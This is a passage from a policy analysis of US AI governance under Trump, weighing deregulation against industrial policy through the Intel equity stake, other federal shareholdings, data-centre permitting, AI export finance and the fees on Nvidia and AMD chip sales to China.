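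The institute uses some of the same evidence as Chen. The Energy Department is to host AI infrastructure on government sites, although Republicans had until recently wanted to abolish the department. Two federal lenders, the Export–Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, are to subsidise AI exports. The institute found this especially odd because a $9 billion package of spending cuts had targeted related foreign programmes only a week earlier. It compares the plan's chapters on infrastructure and workforce training to central planning. It objects even to the edited NIST framework because Washington, though it has changed its priorities for the industry, is still setting them.

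The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* most clearly states the premise behind these arguments, which is that public funding and industrial policy are themselves "forms of regulation", and often among the most consequential. A government that pays for AI will want a say in it. Much of that say will take the form of grant conditions, memos, partnerships and purchasing terms, which never go through notice and comment and do not appear in official lists of rules. The institute calls this "regulatory dark matter" and says that counting regulations therefore cannot measure the whole federal burden. In January 2025 Trump told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. Agencies could meet that target while the government's role in AI grew.

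The institute also worries that a president who builds federal AI programmes for purposes the institute supports will leave them to a successor with different aims. It proposes a national pause on subsidies, central frameworks and public-private partnerships, along with privatisation, lighter antitrust enforcement and fewer safety rules. It would rely on property rights, liability and ordinary law, let states compete over policy, and reject "preemptive national command-and-control". It therefore disagrees with part of the industry as well as with Chen.

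### Where the four part company

Two of the four similar descriptions come from writers in the same circle, Nelson and Chen, so their agreement counts for less. Nelson advises Data & Society and has served on its board, according to Data & Society's *Alondra Nelson*. Chen's brief cites her article, and she praised the brief in a discussion he chaired. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's agreement with Nelson about the facts is stronger evidence, because it opposes most of what she worked for in government.

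They agree on little about what to do. If the Commerce Department published clear criteria for its AI export finance, took comments on them and let rejected companies sue, Nelson would have most of what she asks for, and Alanoca and Lévesque would have more transparency. The institute's objection would not change, because the subsidy would remain. Chen would want to know what workers and local communities were getting for the money.

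Chen and the Competitive Enterprise Institute disagree the most. Chen raises the idea of running parts of the technology sector as public utilities, while the institute blames regulated monopolies for the poor state of American infrastructure and wants privately owned networks. The institute also says that a government that finances AI will "inevitably" seek to shape it, whereas Chen complains that the government took a large stake in Intel and asked for almost no say in the company. The evidence from early 2026 supports Chen on this point, though the institute could answer that the government may still use its shares to seek more influence later.

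### Is all of this regulation?

One objection is that these writers stretch "regulation" to cover everything a government does. Governments tax, buy, lend, educate and guard their borders, and all of it affects AI. If all of it is regulation, no government could ever deregulate AI, and the claim that Trump has not done so would be true by definition. Specialists still use the word in its narrower sense. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the administration "has sought to deregulate at national level" and to stop the states from regulating.

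In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Alanoca and her colleagues call for a taxonomy of AI regulation that would bring "conceptual clarity and a common vocabulary". They use "AI governance" as a wider term that includes soft law, such as agency guidance. By that standard, chip controls are regulation, while a shareholding or a research grant belongs under governance or industrial policy.

Nelson has a fair answer to the objection about the word "regulation". She conceded in the Data & Society discussion that none of her levers looks like regulation "in the textbook sense". Her main claim is that the government does not necessarily steer less when it cuts formal rules, and this does not depend on calling the steering "regulation". But she also spoke of "hyper reregulation", which invites the objection.

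The institute argues that a company responds to a loan condition much as it responds to a rule. That is true of a company that needs the loan, but others can turn down the money and ignore the condition, which they cannot do with a rule. A struggling chipmaker, for example, would find the loan much harder to refuse than a software firm with no federal business would.

The wide definition also needs care because critics can use it against any president. In November 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* warned of a bureaucracy that regulates AI, even though it observed that American policy looked "light-touch" on paper, with no major act of Congress since 2020 and only a modest reporting duty in Biden's order. Nelson makes the same kind of argument against the other party. Hidden regulation can be real in both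 cases, but a critic has to name the policy tool, the official who controls it and the company that behaves differently because of it. Chip licences easily pass that test, while the visa charge passes only in part.

A second objection is that steering an industry does not necessarily protect people from it, and most of those who complain about deregulation are concerned about protection. The government's shares in Intel do not help someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam. The three agencies that Nelson names as weakened all did protective work, while most of the policy tools she says have replaced them concern supply chains, trade and growth. Her own evidence therefore indicates that the public has lost some protection, even if the government now intervenes in other ways.

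Neither she nor Chen denies this, but Chen also argues that the steering makes protection harder to win back. Federal support brings in more investment, and investors need a return, so residents who oppose a data centre or workers who resist software monitoring face a stronger opponent with government backing. This is plausible, though his evidence is mostly about announced programmes, and the effect would take years to show. If the government is both withdrawing protection and steering, then deregulation is a real part of the policy, and "mirage" is the wrong word for it.

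The third objection is that Nelson has an obvious personal interest in showing that the people who discarded her work did not then deregulate. She was a deputy assistant to Biden and acting director of his science office. She was also the architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles that Data & Society calls a cornerstone of the executive order that Trump revoked. She still defends that approach, and in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* she describes governance as an essential component of innovation.

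That interest is a reason to check her examples, and the free-market institute's independent account of the Action Plan helps with this. She already held a wide view of governance before the 2024 election. In *Science, Technology, and Society in the “Modern American Industrial Strategy”*, slides for a talk at Columbia University on 1 November 2024, Nelson (2024) treated AI governance as part of the new industrial policy. She argued that public investment always has effects beyond the economy and that the government ought to have a strategy for those effects.

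A stronger form of the objection concerns Nelson's comparison with Biden rather than her motives. Biden also governed AI without notice and comment. He used an executive order to demand reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, and his first controls on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, took effect before the public could comment on them. To show that accountability has declined, Nelson would need to count these measures alongside Trump's. Alanoca and Lévesque have a stronger argument here because they consider both presidents.

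## Has the government become an owner and financier of the AI industry?

Nelson and Chen both use the government's shares in Intel as a leading example of intervention. Intel designs processors and runs chip factories, and CSIS describes it as the only company based in the United States that can produce advanced chips. The government has also taken stakes in dozens of other companies and offered land, loans and tax relief to firms that build data centres or sell American AI abroad. It now owns parts of the industry's supply chain but none of the leading AI developers. Its largest help to the industry has probably come through tax and tariff policy.

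### What the government got from Intel

On 22 August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, for about $8.9 billion, an average of $20.47 a share. It used money that the Biden administration had already awarded to Intel as grants. Intel (2025) told the Securities and Exchange Commission that about $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of its main CHIPS Act award. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence. Without the deal, Intel would have received both sums without giving up any shares, provided it met the conditions.

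The department also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent within five years. At Intel's share price in early December 2026, using them would gain the department about $9.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants therefore strongly discourage Intel from selling its factories, and they steer the company more plainly than any other term in the deal.

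The department has no board seat and must vote with the board, except on a breach of the agreement or an attempt to unwind or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The agreement ruled out a sale for the first year, until late August 2026, so officials could not have acted during that time on the threat to sell that Chen imagines. It now allows a sale only through an offering spread among many buyers.

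Officials also gave up some control. Under the original grant agreement, the department released money as Intel reached construction milestones and could withhold it if Intel finished a project late. The new deal cancelled Intel's duties as far as the law allows, except those for Secure Enclave. Chen notes that CHIPS money had carried conditions such as childcare for workers, and that the Action Plan rejects "extraneous policy requirements" on publicly funded projects. The largest equity deal of Trump's term thus reduced Intel's duties, which supports the deregulation reading.

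The stake has been a good investment on paper. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued it at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026, when Intel's shares closed at a record, and about $24 billion on 6 November. By midday on 4 December the share price was $59.70, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). At that price the government's 433.3 million shares are worth about $26 billion, nearly three times what it gave for them. That total includes all the shares set aside for the Secure Enclave programme, which Intel releases only as it receives the programme's payments. Trump told CNBC in July that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months", though the paper gain had peaked at about $52 billion.

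### Whether the deal was legal, and whether Intel had a choice

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, argues in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that no law allows the government to acquire stock in Intel or any other publicly held company. He is suing Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf, and asks the court to cancel the government's shares. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported that he filed the case in a Delaware state court on 5 March 2026. The case reached federal court on 10 April, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists it as a challenge to an agency's decision. A judge will hear it on 10 December.

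The CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees and does not mention buying shares. Chen points out that a failed amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren would have let the government take equity. Its failure suggests that Congress did not think the Act granted this power, though a failed amendment is weak evidence of what a law means. The government's best argument is probably a general clause that lets the Commerce secretary make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary thinks appropriate. A White House spokesperson defended the deal as an exercise of executive authority to get "the best bargain for the American taxpayer", according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). But Intel warned investors in its filing that Congress, a court or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void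 or voidable".

Paisner also claims that the government extorted the shares. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office four days later. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents, first reported by WIRED, about what followed. David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later.

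Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Paisner's own figures partly support them. By June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its main award, and the department owed it another $850 million. The remaining roughly $4.8 billion depended on future construction, and Trump had told Congress in March to get rid of the CHIPS Act. The deal gave Intel this money early and removed most of the conditions, so Paisner exaggerates in saying that Intel received no meaningful consideration. But the directors decided after the president had attacked their chief executive and a government lawyer had warned them of unspecified consequences. A law that set terms for every chipmaker would not have put one company in that position.

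### The later stakes

Officials went on to make many smaller deals. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker (Hillman, 2026), lists 39 deals worth $27.7 billion that the government had announced by 30 July 2026. The Commerce Department took part in 24 of them. In late November, CBS News gave a slightly higher count in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

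*Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that no agency publishes an official list of the government's stakes, so all these figures come from outsiders. The libertarian Cato Institute maintains the *Government Ownership Dashboard*, which records the terms of each announced deal and links to any source documents. Counts differ partly because people disagree about what qualifies as a stake. *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* (Rumage) lists eleven companies, including Nvidia, which agreed to pay the government a share of its chip sales to China but gave it no stock.

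The table shows the main deals after or shortly before Intel's, using details from Rumage, Chen and CSIS.

| Company | Date | What the government provided | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | June 2025 | Approval of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel | A "golden share" with a veto over some decisions |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | July 2025 | $400m for shares, a $150m loan, a ten-year price floor and a promise to buy magnets | 15 per cent, and a bar on share buybacks |
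| Lithium Americas | October 2025 | Deferral of $182m in loan payments | 5 per cent of the company and 5 per cent of its mining venture with General Motors |
| Trilogy Metals (copper and cobalt) | October 2025 | $35.6m | 10 per cent, and the right to appoint a director for three years |
| Westinghouse (nuclear reactors) | October 2025 | Help with finance and permits for $80bn of reactors | 20 per cent of proceeds above $17.5bn, and a possible 8 per cent stake if the company goes public |
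| Vulcan Elements (magnets) | November 2025 | A $620m loan and $50m of CHIPS money | $50m of equity, and the right to buy more at a set price |
| ReElement (mineral recycling) | November 2025 | An $80m loan | The right to buy shares at a set price |
| xLight (lasers for chipmaking) | December 2025 | $150m of CHIPS money | $150m of equity |
| USA Rare Earth | January 2026 | Up to $277m in funding and $1.3bn in loans | Shares and warrants |

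On 21 May 2026 the government added stakes in nine quantum computing companies, according to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies*, from the investment newsletter Moe On Margin. Quantum computers are experimental machines that may one day solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, but today's AI systems do not run on them.

Most of these companies are only indirectly connected to AI. In the table, only xLight works on chipmaking. The mineral companies supply magnets and metals that data centres and chip factories need, but so do carmakers and the armed forces, and officials have mostly justified the deals by citing American dependence on China. Intel accounts for about a third of the $27.7 billion. The portfolio is good evidence of an active industrial policy, but the same officials would have reason to pursue much of that policy even without AI.

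### Has ownership changed what companies do?

The clearest case is in steel, where the government used its golden share in September 2025 to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois, according to Rumage. An official reversed the company's business decision without a general rule on when a steelmaker may close a plant. MP Materials cannot buy back its own shares, which pushes the company to spend its money on production or save it.

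Similar intervention is harder to find at Intel. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the deal, Lutnick denied any intention of meddling in the business and told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares. The government instead received ordinary voting shares and made a promise about how it would use them. Chen saw little interest among officials in influencing the companies the government partly owns, and no order to Intel like the one to U.S. Steel has come to light since.

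Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute predicted in August 2025 that the government's stake would put Intel under constant pressure to make decisions that suited whichever party held power. The government has no board seat, but officials do not need one to apply such pressure. CSIS points out that the government is both an investor in Intel and the regulator of its industry, for instance through export controls. Intel gave its shareholders a similar warning in its filing, and added that government ownership might bring extra regulation abroad, where the company earned 76 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

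Intel has paid more attention to Washington. Early in his time as chief executive, Tan had the government affairs team report directly to him, and in December 2025 Intel announced that one of Trump's economic advisers would lead the team. But Trump had demanded Tan's resignation, so Tan had reason to court him whether or not the government owned shares.

Pressure might also affect Intel's customers. According to Fortune, some analysts wondered in August 2025 whether companies would order more Intel chips to please Trump. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Intel, and in December 2026 Tesla was reportedly discussing using Intel's factories to make its AI chips. Neither proves that anyone acted to please the president. Nvidia may have expected a profit, and its stake had risen sharply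 in value by November. A deal would give Tesla a backup if its own chipmaking project fell behind.

Lincicome's prediction is plausible for Intel but unproven. Informal pressure is hard to detect, and Shapiro's remarks became public only because a shareholder sued. The U.S. Steel case is better evidence that the government will use a formal veto when it has one.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

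In June 2026 Trump discussed extending public ownership to the companies that build AI models. He wanted developers to voluntarily give the government stakes and said he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Axios calculated that 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, more than twice what the Intel shares were worth that December.

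Sanders proposed a much larger measure, a bill that would make the leading AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock. The stock would go into a public fund that shares its gains with the population. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on certain economic matters. But Sanders's bill would impose the same duty on every company it covers, whereas Trump would negotiate with each company.

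David Sacks, who had recently left as Trump's chief AI adviser, had publicly cautioned against such stakes. He objected on libertarian grounds and worried about what Democrats might do with the shares once they held power. Free-market groups had the same worry about Trump's other AI programmes.

Trump said he would soon meet technology companies to discuss a partnership. By early December, the government had not taken a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading developer, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. The government's next stake may instead be in Nvidia, which CBS News named in November as a possible target.

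Public stakes in AI developers could strengthen the case for deregulation, at least inside the government. As Axios observed, the government would gain financially if the companies grew, which fits Trump's preference for leaving them alone. An official considering a costly safety rule would know that it could reduce the value of the public's shares.

### Permits, land and money for data centres

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, mainly supports the AI industry's physical infrastructure. It covers data centres and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if officials select it for other reasons.

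The order's main benefit is faster environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, often with public comment. Agencies can skip the full study for "categorical exclusions", types of action they have found normally do little harm. The order tells agencies to identify existing exclusions that data centres can use and to create new ones. It also presumes that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review.

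This is direct deregulation because it removes a legal step meant to protect the public. Chen warns that communities will have fewer chances to object before construction begins. Civil rights groups fear that data centres will displace minority neighbourhoods, as highways and other projects did.

The same exemption is also industrial policy, because officials chose who gets it. A large AI data centre can qualify, but a hospital or housing estate with the same effect on a wetland cannot. The exemption therefore lowers one industry's costs relative to others, much as a subsidy would. If Congress repealed the 1970 law for everyone, builders would have fewer duties but no industry would gain an advantage.

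The exemption also matters most where the government is already involved. A data centre on private land that needs only state and local permits usually requires no federal review. Review is normally required when a developer wants federal land, a federal permit or substantial federal money, all of which the administration is offering. Officials are therefore helping projects while removing the review that their help would normally trigger. The exemption is both deregulation, because it removes a duty, and intervention, because it favours a particular industry.

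Trump kept Biden's idea of leasing federal land for AI data centres but revoked his order, which required developers to supply new clean power and meet labour standards. Trump has also opened federal land to coal projects and allowed privately funded nuclear reactors on Energy Department property, partly to power AI.

The government's financial help is less certain. The loans, guarantees and other support in Order 14318 came without a budget. Some companies wanted more support. When the president's science office asked the public which rules hindered AI, OpenAI asked for public money in its reply. It proposed extending the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would take an act of Congress, and pointed to federal loan programmes that could pay for power lines. OpenAI argued that this would "de-risk early investment" and bring in private capital.

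Congress has already given the industry a large tax benefit. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of certain equipment in the year they buy it. Otherwise they would spread most deductions for servers over several years. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's federal tax bill by up to $210 million, but it can't deduct those servers again in later years, so the effect is similar to an interest-free loan. Factories and farms can use the same rule, so it is weak evidence that the government is steering AI, although few industries buy as much equipment.

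The tariff exemption for computers is more selective. Trump imposed tariffs on a wide range of imports but exempted the machines that fill data centres, which is the source of the $19 billion that Chen counts for 2025. Importers of other machinery had to pay, so the exemption favoured one kind of investment over another, although a free trader could say that the government only refrained from taxing these goods.

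### Exports and the Genesis Mission

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the programme to export full packages of American AI, on the same day as the data centre order. The Commerce Department picks the packages, and those it picks can get several kinds of federal help. The Export-Import Bank can lend to buyers or guarantee their loans, the International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies.

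Dean Ball, the Action Plan's main author, said the programme is mainly meant to get AI data centres built in other countries. He argued that American companies cannot compete at all in some important countries without public finance, and that such finance would speed construction in others. Chen cites research finding that about half of the projects that foreign investors had announced outside the United States and China since 2022 were still under construction in late 2025.

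Chen warns that a country that buys the whole package will struggle to replace one part with a foreign or local product. That would give Washington lasting influence over the buyer. The programme is industrial policy because officials pick the exporters, but it puts no duty on American companies that prefer to sell without help. As with the data centre order, Trump gave existing agencies new tasks and attached no new funding.

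The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, brings AI companies into government science. The order required the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform where researchers can train models and run automated experiments. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

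These agreements are statements of intent to cooperate. The companies may gain access to unusual scientific data and a route to future contracts, while the laboratories get better tools. The department also announced more than $320 million for related projects that December. The programme makes the government a partner and potential customer of the developers, but gives it no ownership of them. The department has done much the same with supercomputer makers for decades, so the programme is weaker evidence of state intervention than its publicity might suggest.

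### How much money has moved

Announcements about AI often combine public spending, private plans and loans not yet made. Stargate, the $500 billion data centre venture that Trump presented at the White House in January 2025, is a private project by OpenAI and its partners, and Chen notes that it does not involve public funds. The $80 billion in the Westinghouse deal is the planned cost of reactors. The $27.7 billion in the Council on Foreign Relations tracker is closer to public investment, but it is the value of announced deals, some of which depend on later conditions.

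The sums the government has clearly paid are smaller. Intel received the $5.7 billion from its main award soon after it signed the deal, and it receives the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave in stages. The Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials. Lost tariff revenue also costs the public $19 billion, more than twice the price of the Intel stake.

In January 2026 Chen called the sums of public money modest, which was still a fair description of direct investment at the end of the year. The five technology companies that Chen cites invested $342 billion in 2025, over twelve times the value of all the equity deals the government had announced by July 2026. "Modest" describes the tax and tariff relief less well. That relief also leaves companies free to decide what to build, whereas the veto over U.S. Steel kept a plant open at no cash cost to the government.

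## What do the chip export deals show?

In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from one chip in China in exchange for permission to sell it there. It has not given the government any shares. That December Trump asked for 25 per cent for a much stronger chip. He could ask for a payment because Nvidia legally needed a licence to ship either chip to China, and Congress has left officials wide freedom to grant or refuse one.

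### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catalogues them in the Commerce Control List, with technical thresholds for each. BIS measures AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

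An exporter checks whether its chip is above the threshold and whether the list requires a licence for the destination. If both are true and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a licence and name the buyer and the intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the controls also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so controls limited to American-made goods would miss many of them.

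The regulations also set out how officials judge an application. Under a "presumption of denial" they nearly always refuse. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale. Switching between these policies can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list. Some bargaining is normal, and the BIS regulations allow officials to ask an applicant to accept conditions, usually on who will use the item and how. After warning an applicant of refusal, officials can also pause the deadline for a decision while they negotiate changes to the application.

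The bureau can send a single company an "is-informed" letter that requires a licence for something the list does not cover. The company may then have to stop a sale that its rival can still make. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a trade lawyer on these "competitive challenges". The Biden administration also used the letters, sending them to chip companies in 2022 shortly before it published its first general controls on advanced chips. By July 2024 the bureau was giving companies and universities written advice on how to respond, according to CM Trade Law (2024).

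### From the diffusion rule to the 15 per cent deal

With the diffusion rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set chip export terms for the whole world in advance. The rule let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips fairly freely and continued to shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries each got a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, though approved data centre companies could exceed it. Exporters had to add up the processing performance of the chips in each application so that BIS could count the total against the country's quota.

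Chip companies and allied governments protested. The bureau gave up enforcing the rule two days before most of the duties were due to begin, but took eighteen months to replace it. The rule had also written some of the bureau's older guidance into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion in the meantime over whether those parts still applied.

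While officials were loosening the rules for most of the world, they tightened them for one chip, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed it for China to stay just below the thresholds the Biden administration set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, although the thresholds on the public list had not changed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025).

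In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to license the chip after all. Trump said at a press conference on 11 August that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent of the revenue and they had settled on 15. AMD accepted the same share for its own China chip. Axios' *Trump's command capitalism playbook signals a new economic era* cites a Financial Times report that no company had previously promised part of its revenue for an export licence.

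The administration announced a price before it had a way to collect it. The White House press secretary said the next day that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Nvidia then told investors that officials expected 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. By late August a few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had reported no sales under them (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia eventually earned about $60 million under those licences, just over 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter when the government stopped them.

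### The price for stronger chips

According to Pillsbury, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse any application to send the H200 to China. The H200 has six to seven times the processing performance of the H20 by the bureau's measure.

This time the administration published its terms. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. It capped each chip's sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment. On 14 January Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the same chips under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security.

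The chips would normally go straight from Taiwan to China, but the testing requirement brings them through the United States, where the importer owes the tariff. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the tariff may apply only to chips headed abroad. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded that the combination of testing requirement and tariff "effectively imposes a 25 percent export fee". *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026) cites several industry executives who said that officials had designed the tariff to collect the agreed payments and protect them from legal challenge.

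The first H200s went to China in the summer of 2026 and made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's export control bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

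But China's government was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's reported sales would come to less than $6,000 for each of those chips, far below the usual price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate was too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

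### New limits and the smuggling inquiries

Also in mid-November, the bureau issued a rule that finally repealed most of the diffusion rule and added new restrictions. Chinese companies had been able to use data centres outside China to rent chips that they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is American.

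The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public could comment only afterwards. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the department relied on its exemption from notice and comment under the 2018 Act. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster warns that officials made "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

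Congress was by then investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China without licences. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that the company had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

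Senators also asked about the government's part in the deals. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

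### What $1 billion of sales would bring in

Under the August 2025 terms, Nvidia would have paid the government $150 million on $1 billion of H20 sales. Its gross margin that summer was about 72 per cent, so those chips would have cost about $280 million to make. That would have left Nvidia with about $570 million, compared with nothing if it had no licence. Its real position was even better, because it had already written off many of the chips.

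The Congressional Research Service notes that when Trump announced the 25 per cent, he did not specify the sum it applied to. A 25 per cent share of $1 billion in H200 sales would be $250 million. But a tariff is charged on the value declared at the border, which can differ from the price the final customer pays. If Nvidia's chips were declared at $600 million, the duty would be only $150 million.

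The first deal probably raised no money. A 15 per cent share of Nvidia's $60 million would have been $9 million, and no published rule or contract for collecting it is known. The second deal almost certainly raised money, because the importer owes customs duty whenever a licensed H200 enters the country for testing. If the declared value matched the sale price, the duty on the $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. That is a small sum for the Treasury and for a company with Nvidia's revenue, and the chips' effect on Chinese AI matters much more than the fee.

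### Is the fee legal?

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The 15 per cent deal seems to break this ban, since the companies promised the money in return for licences and no other law required it. The 25 per cent tariff is easier to defend. The government can say it is an ordinary import duty under a different statute, and that it would not apply to a chip made in an American factory and sent to China. Opponents reply that the tariff and the licence rule appeared within days of each other and carried out a single bargain. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban.

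The Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because Congress cannot change it with an ordinary law. Its Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports. The government had called it a user fee, but exporters paid according to the value of their cargo rather than their use of the harbours. The chip tariff is also based on value, and the administration does not appear to have defended it as a fee for a service.

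The government's best answer is that it collects the money when chips enter the country, not when they leave. But the chips probably enter only because the bureau requires the test. Routing them through the United States may even have weakened the government's case, because chips that leave an American laboratory for China are clearly "exported from any State," while chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China arguably are not.

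Section 232, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product, is also in dispute. The Supreme Court accepted import licence fees under this law in 1976. In February 2026 it contrasted Section 232, which authorises duties, with an emergency law that does not. In his proclamation, Trump says the country depends too heavily on foreign chips. But a tariff on chips that stop briefly on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence, and the exemptions cover most of the chips Americans use.

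A court may never settle these questions. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, but if they won, the government could refuse their licences, which would end the sales as well as the fee. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records. Congress could act instead. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally prohibit licences to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by a joint resolution.

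### How each reading explains the deals

The deregulation reading fits the broad direction of policy until November 2026. The administration dropped a worldwide licensing system and let Nvidia apply to sell China a chip that Biden's officials would almost certainly have blocked. Critics who worry about China's military call this a dangerous loosening. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former Asia adviser, told Congress the administration was on the "wrong track", according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026).

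But this reading leaves out the H20 and the November rule. When Trump took office, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence or payment. His administration stopped the sales, then let them resume in exchange for payment. The November rule requires licences for five countries that the abandoned diffusion rule would have covered.

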